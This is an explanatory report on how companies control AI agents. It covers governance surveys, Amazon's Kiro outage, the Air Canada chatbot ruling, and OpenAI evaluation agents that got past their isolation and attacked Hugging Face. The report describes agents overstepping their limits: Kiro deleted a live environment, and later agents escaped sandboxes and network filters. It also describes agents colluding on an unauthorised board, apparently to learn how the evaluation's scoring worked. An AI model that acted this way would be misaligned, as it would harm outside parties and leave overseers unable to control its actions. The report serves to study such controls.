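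The complaint about waiting is still plausible, and Bradesco's tree suggests one remedy, which is to let low-risk projects skip the committee when their controls are already settled. Cox Automotive instead paused its wider AI rollout once, built shared identity controls and guardrails, and then let staff build on them. Duncan Macdonald of Standard Bank, which works in 22 countries, told AWS that he didn't want restrictions in two countries to affect the other 20. At the retailer, the governance office could attach a national restriction to that country's accounts instead of the root.

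*Reimagine 2026* advises companies to start with human approval, give an agent more autonomy once it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing it again: "Treat it like probation for a new hire." The comparison is limited by scale, because a manager can read most of what a new clerk does in the first month, while the refund agent would decide about 300,000 cases in that time. Its probation therefore has to rely on a test with known answers and a random sample of its decisions.

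Staff also have to trust the controls. At the Houston Methodist hospital, a doctor challenged the chief executive, Roberta Schwartz, because he assumed an AI project meant that leaders were reading his messages. They weren't, but staff needed a year with the system before they believed that it looked for patterns across groups and did not examine personal content. The retailer's log of how long each reviewer spent on each case is likely to raise the same suspicion, and it does track individuals.

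### Surveys and their sponsors

A survey that AWS commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners found that 24 per cent of European businesses had a documented approach to responsible AI and 10 per cent had a data governance strategy. *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential 2026* (2026), an analysis of the survey by the newsletter Superintelligence, gives the sample as 17,000 business leaders in 17 markets. A company could have a documented approach without any software to enforce it.

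*98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports a survey that Caylent, a firm that builds systems on AWS for other companies, commissioned from the polling company Censuswide. The SANS Institute's survey on identity security, which ITPro cites, is the closest to independent, because SANS sells training and not cloud services.

| | Strand Partners for AWS | Censuswide for Caylent | SANS Institute |
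|---|---|---|---|
| Published | By March 2026 | August 2026 | April 2026 |
| Who answered | 17,000 business leaders in 17 European markets | 200 senior leaders at US and Canadian organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Organisations asked about identity security |
| Main result on control | 24% have a documented approach to responsible AI | 83% rate guardrails at least as important as model intelligence for faster adoption | 76% report sharp growth in identities that belong to software |
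| Sponsor's interest | Sells cloud services and governance tools | Sells the building and running of such systems | Sells security training |

The first two surveys differ widely on how many companies run agents. In Caylent's survey, 59.5 per cent of the leaders said their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. In the European survey, about a quarter of businesses had heard of agentic AI, and 3 per cent of those had fully deployed it, or about 0.7 per cent of all businesses. AWS (2026) gives similar figures for Germany, where 22 per cent had heard of it and 4 per cent of those had fully deployed it.

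Most of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed. The European sample includes small firms, while everyone in Caylent's works for a large organisation and reported being actively engaged with agentic AI. The surveys' wording also differs, and a company can run one agent in production without having "fully deployed" the technology. The retailer could therefore find surveys to support very different claims about what its competitors are doing.

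None of the three measured whether the controls work. SANS says organisations are creating significant blind spots because agents have deep access to important systems. *Reimagine 2026* gives an example of why usage figures are a poor measure of benefit. One organisation looked 88 per cent "adopted" early on, but AI produced better work there in fewer than one in 5,000 sessions.

### The Kiro outage

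The Financial Times reported that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. The report relies on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to Briefly's digest of the press coverage, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and the outage affected parts of mainland China.

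In a published reply, Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 AWS regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The reply doesn't give a duration or deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

Both accounts can be right. AWS said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, The Stack reports. Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it changes anything live, but it had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad because of a human error. The failure was therefore in the application layer, in the permissions underneath the approval gate. AWS advises customers to give agents separate permissions, and if Kiro had had its own narrow identity, it couldn't have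 used the engineer's excess permissions.

Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That is true of the permissions but less convincing about the deletion, because an engineer with the same rights would probably have hesitated before deleting a whole live environment to fix a fault in it. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

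Amazon answered for the outage in public, but by calling it "user error" it blamed whoever was at the keyboard. Someone, possibly a different person, had also given the role too many permissions. A retailer that wrote "reviewer error" in the same circumstances would overlook the permissions row in its responsibility table.

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or make clear whether the rule covers access for an agent. Brandwine's doubts about repeated approvals hardly apply here, because production access is rarely granted, but the review helps only if the reviewer can see everything the role allows. In the TechRadar opinion piece *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, a director at a company that assesses software quality goes further, arguing that agents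 should get production access only after their work has passed tests, scans and human review.

The number of outages is disputed. The Financial Times reported at least two that involved AI tools, and Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, the other incident didn't touch any customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may be about what counts as affecting AWS. Both sides have motives. Amazon sells Kiro, and Gizmodo reports that it has steered its engineers towards Kiro when some would rather use a competitor's tool.

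### The Air Canada chatbot

The Air Canada case is better documented because a tribunal published its findings. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the week, but didn't get the reduction.

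Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

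The application layer failed first, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the policy. Of the usual guardrails, only a filter that compares answers with source documents might have caught it, since the answer was polite and triggered no payment.

Human staff then failed too. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate reduced fare, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. In February 2023 another employee looked at the screenshot and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but still didn't pay. The retailer's reviewer was in much the same position with the island customer.

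Air Canada had to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. It had told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The ruling doesn't mention any other change, or a chatbot supplier that might have shared the cost.

The award seems to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the ruling gives $1,630.36. The reduced price of the first flight should be $464.23, but the ruling gives $474.23. Moffatt had the difference between the fares right, and Rivers replaced it with a figure that was off by $10. Human review produced a much fairer result than the chatbot did, but it also introduced two addition errors that a spreadsheet would have avoided.

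The ruling may not be about generative AI, though lawyers and vendors often cite it that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that did produce its terms might do better. The reasoning on responsibility doesn't depend on either point. Rivers held that it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot, which would also cover a wrong answer from a refund agent.

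### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's controls failed during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Mint reports that the models being tested got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they carried out about 17,600 logged actions over several days.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

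According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Because OpenAI did not recognise the attack until a week after it ended, people on the loop could not intervene to stop it.

OpenAI published its findings and, as Axios reported in August, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The problem recurred in another form on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused much of its other work with its most capable models. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu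 Agency reported. As with Kiro, there was meant to be a boundary, but somebody had set it up wrongly.

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, so a responsibility table that OpenAI drew up with its suppliers and customers would not have listed it. For the retailer, the closest equivalent is a shopper whose bank details leak even though she never used the refund agent.

If the retailer ran 700 copies of its agent, each with a daily limit of $5,000, they could together pay out $3.5 million a day without any copy exceeding its limit. The retailer should therefore also cap total payments from the account, whichever agent requests them.

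### How a failure becomes public

Each of these cases became public because someone outside management exposed it. Employees talked to a newspaper, a customer went to a tribunal, and a company that had been attacked disclosed the attack. Ordinary wrong refusals rarely become public this way. Moffatt pursued the airline for almost 15 months over several hundred dollars, and few people would do the same over a $40 shirt. The public record therefore over-represents dramatic failures and persistent customers.

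Successful interventions appear even less often in that record. Amazon has a process called Correction of Error, in which staff examine incidents even when no customer noticed, but AWS never published its internal report on the Kiro outage. When a reviewer stops a payment for a coat that nobody returned, the company logs it but has little reason to publish it. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many changes Kiro made safely that December, or how many bad ones the two-person sign-off caught, so we can't tell from the outage how often such agents fail.

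Even a single case can show that something is possible. The Kiro outage shows that an agent can act without its usual approval if it borrows broad enough permissions, whichever side is right about the word "AI". But one case isn't enough to decide whether a company should spend its next $100,000 on permissions or on reviewers. To decide that, the retailer needs its own record of each payment that the gateway or a reviewer stopped, whether stopping it was right, and how the agent came to propose it.
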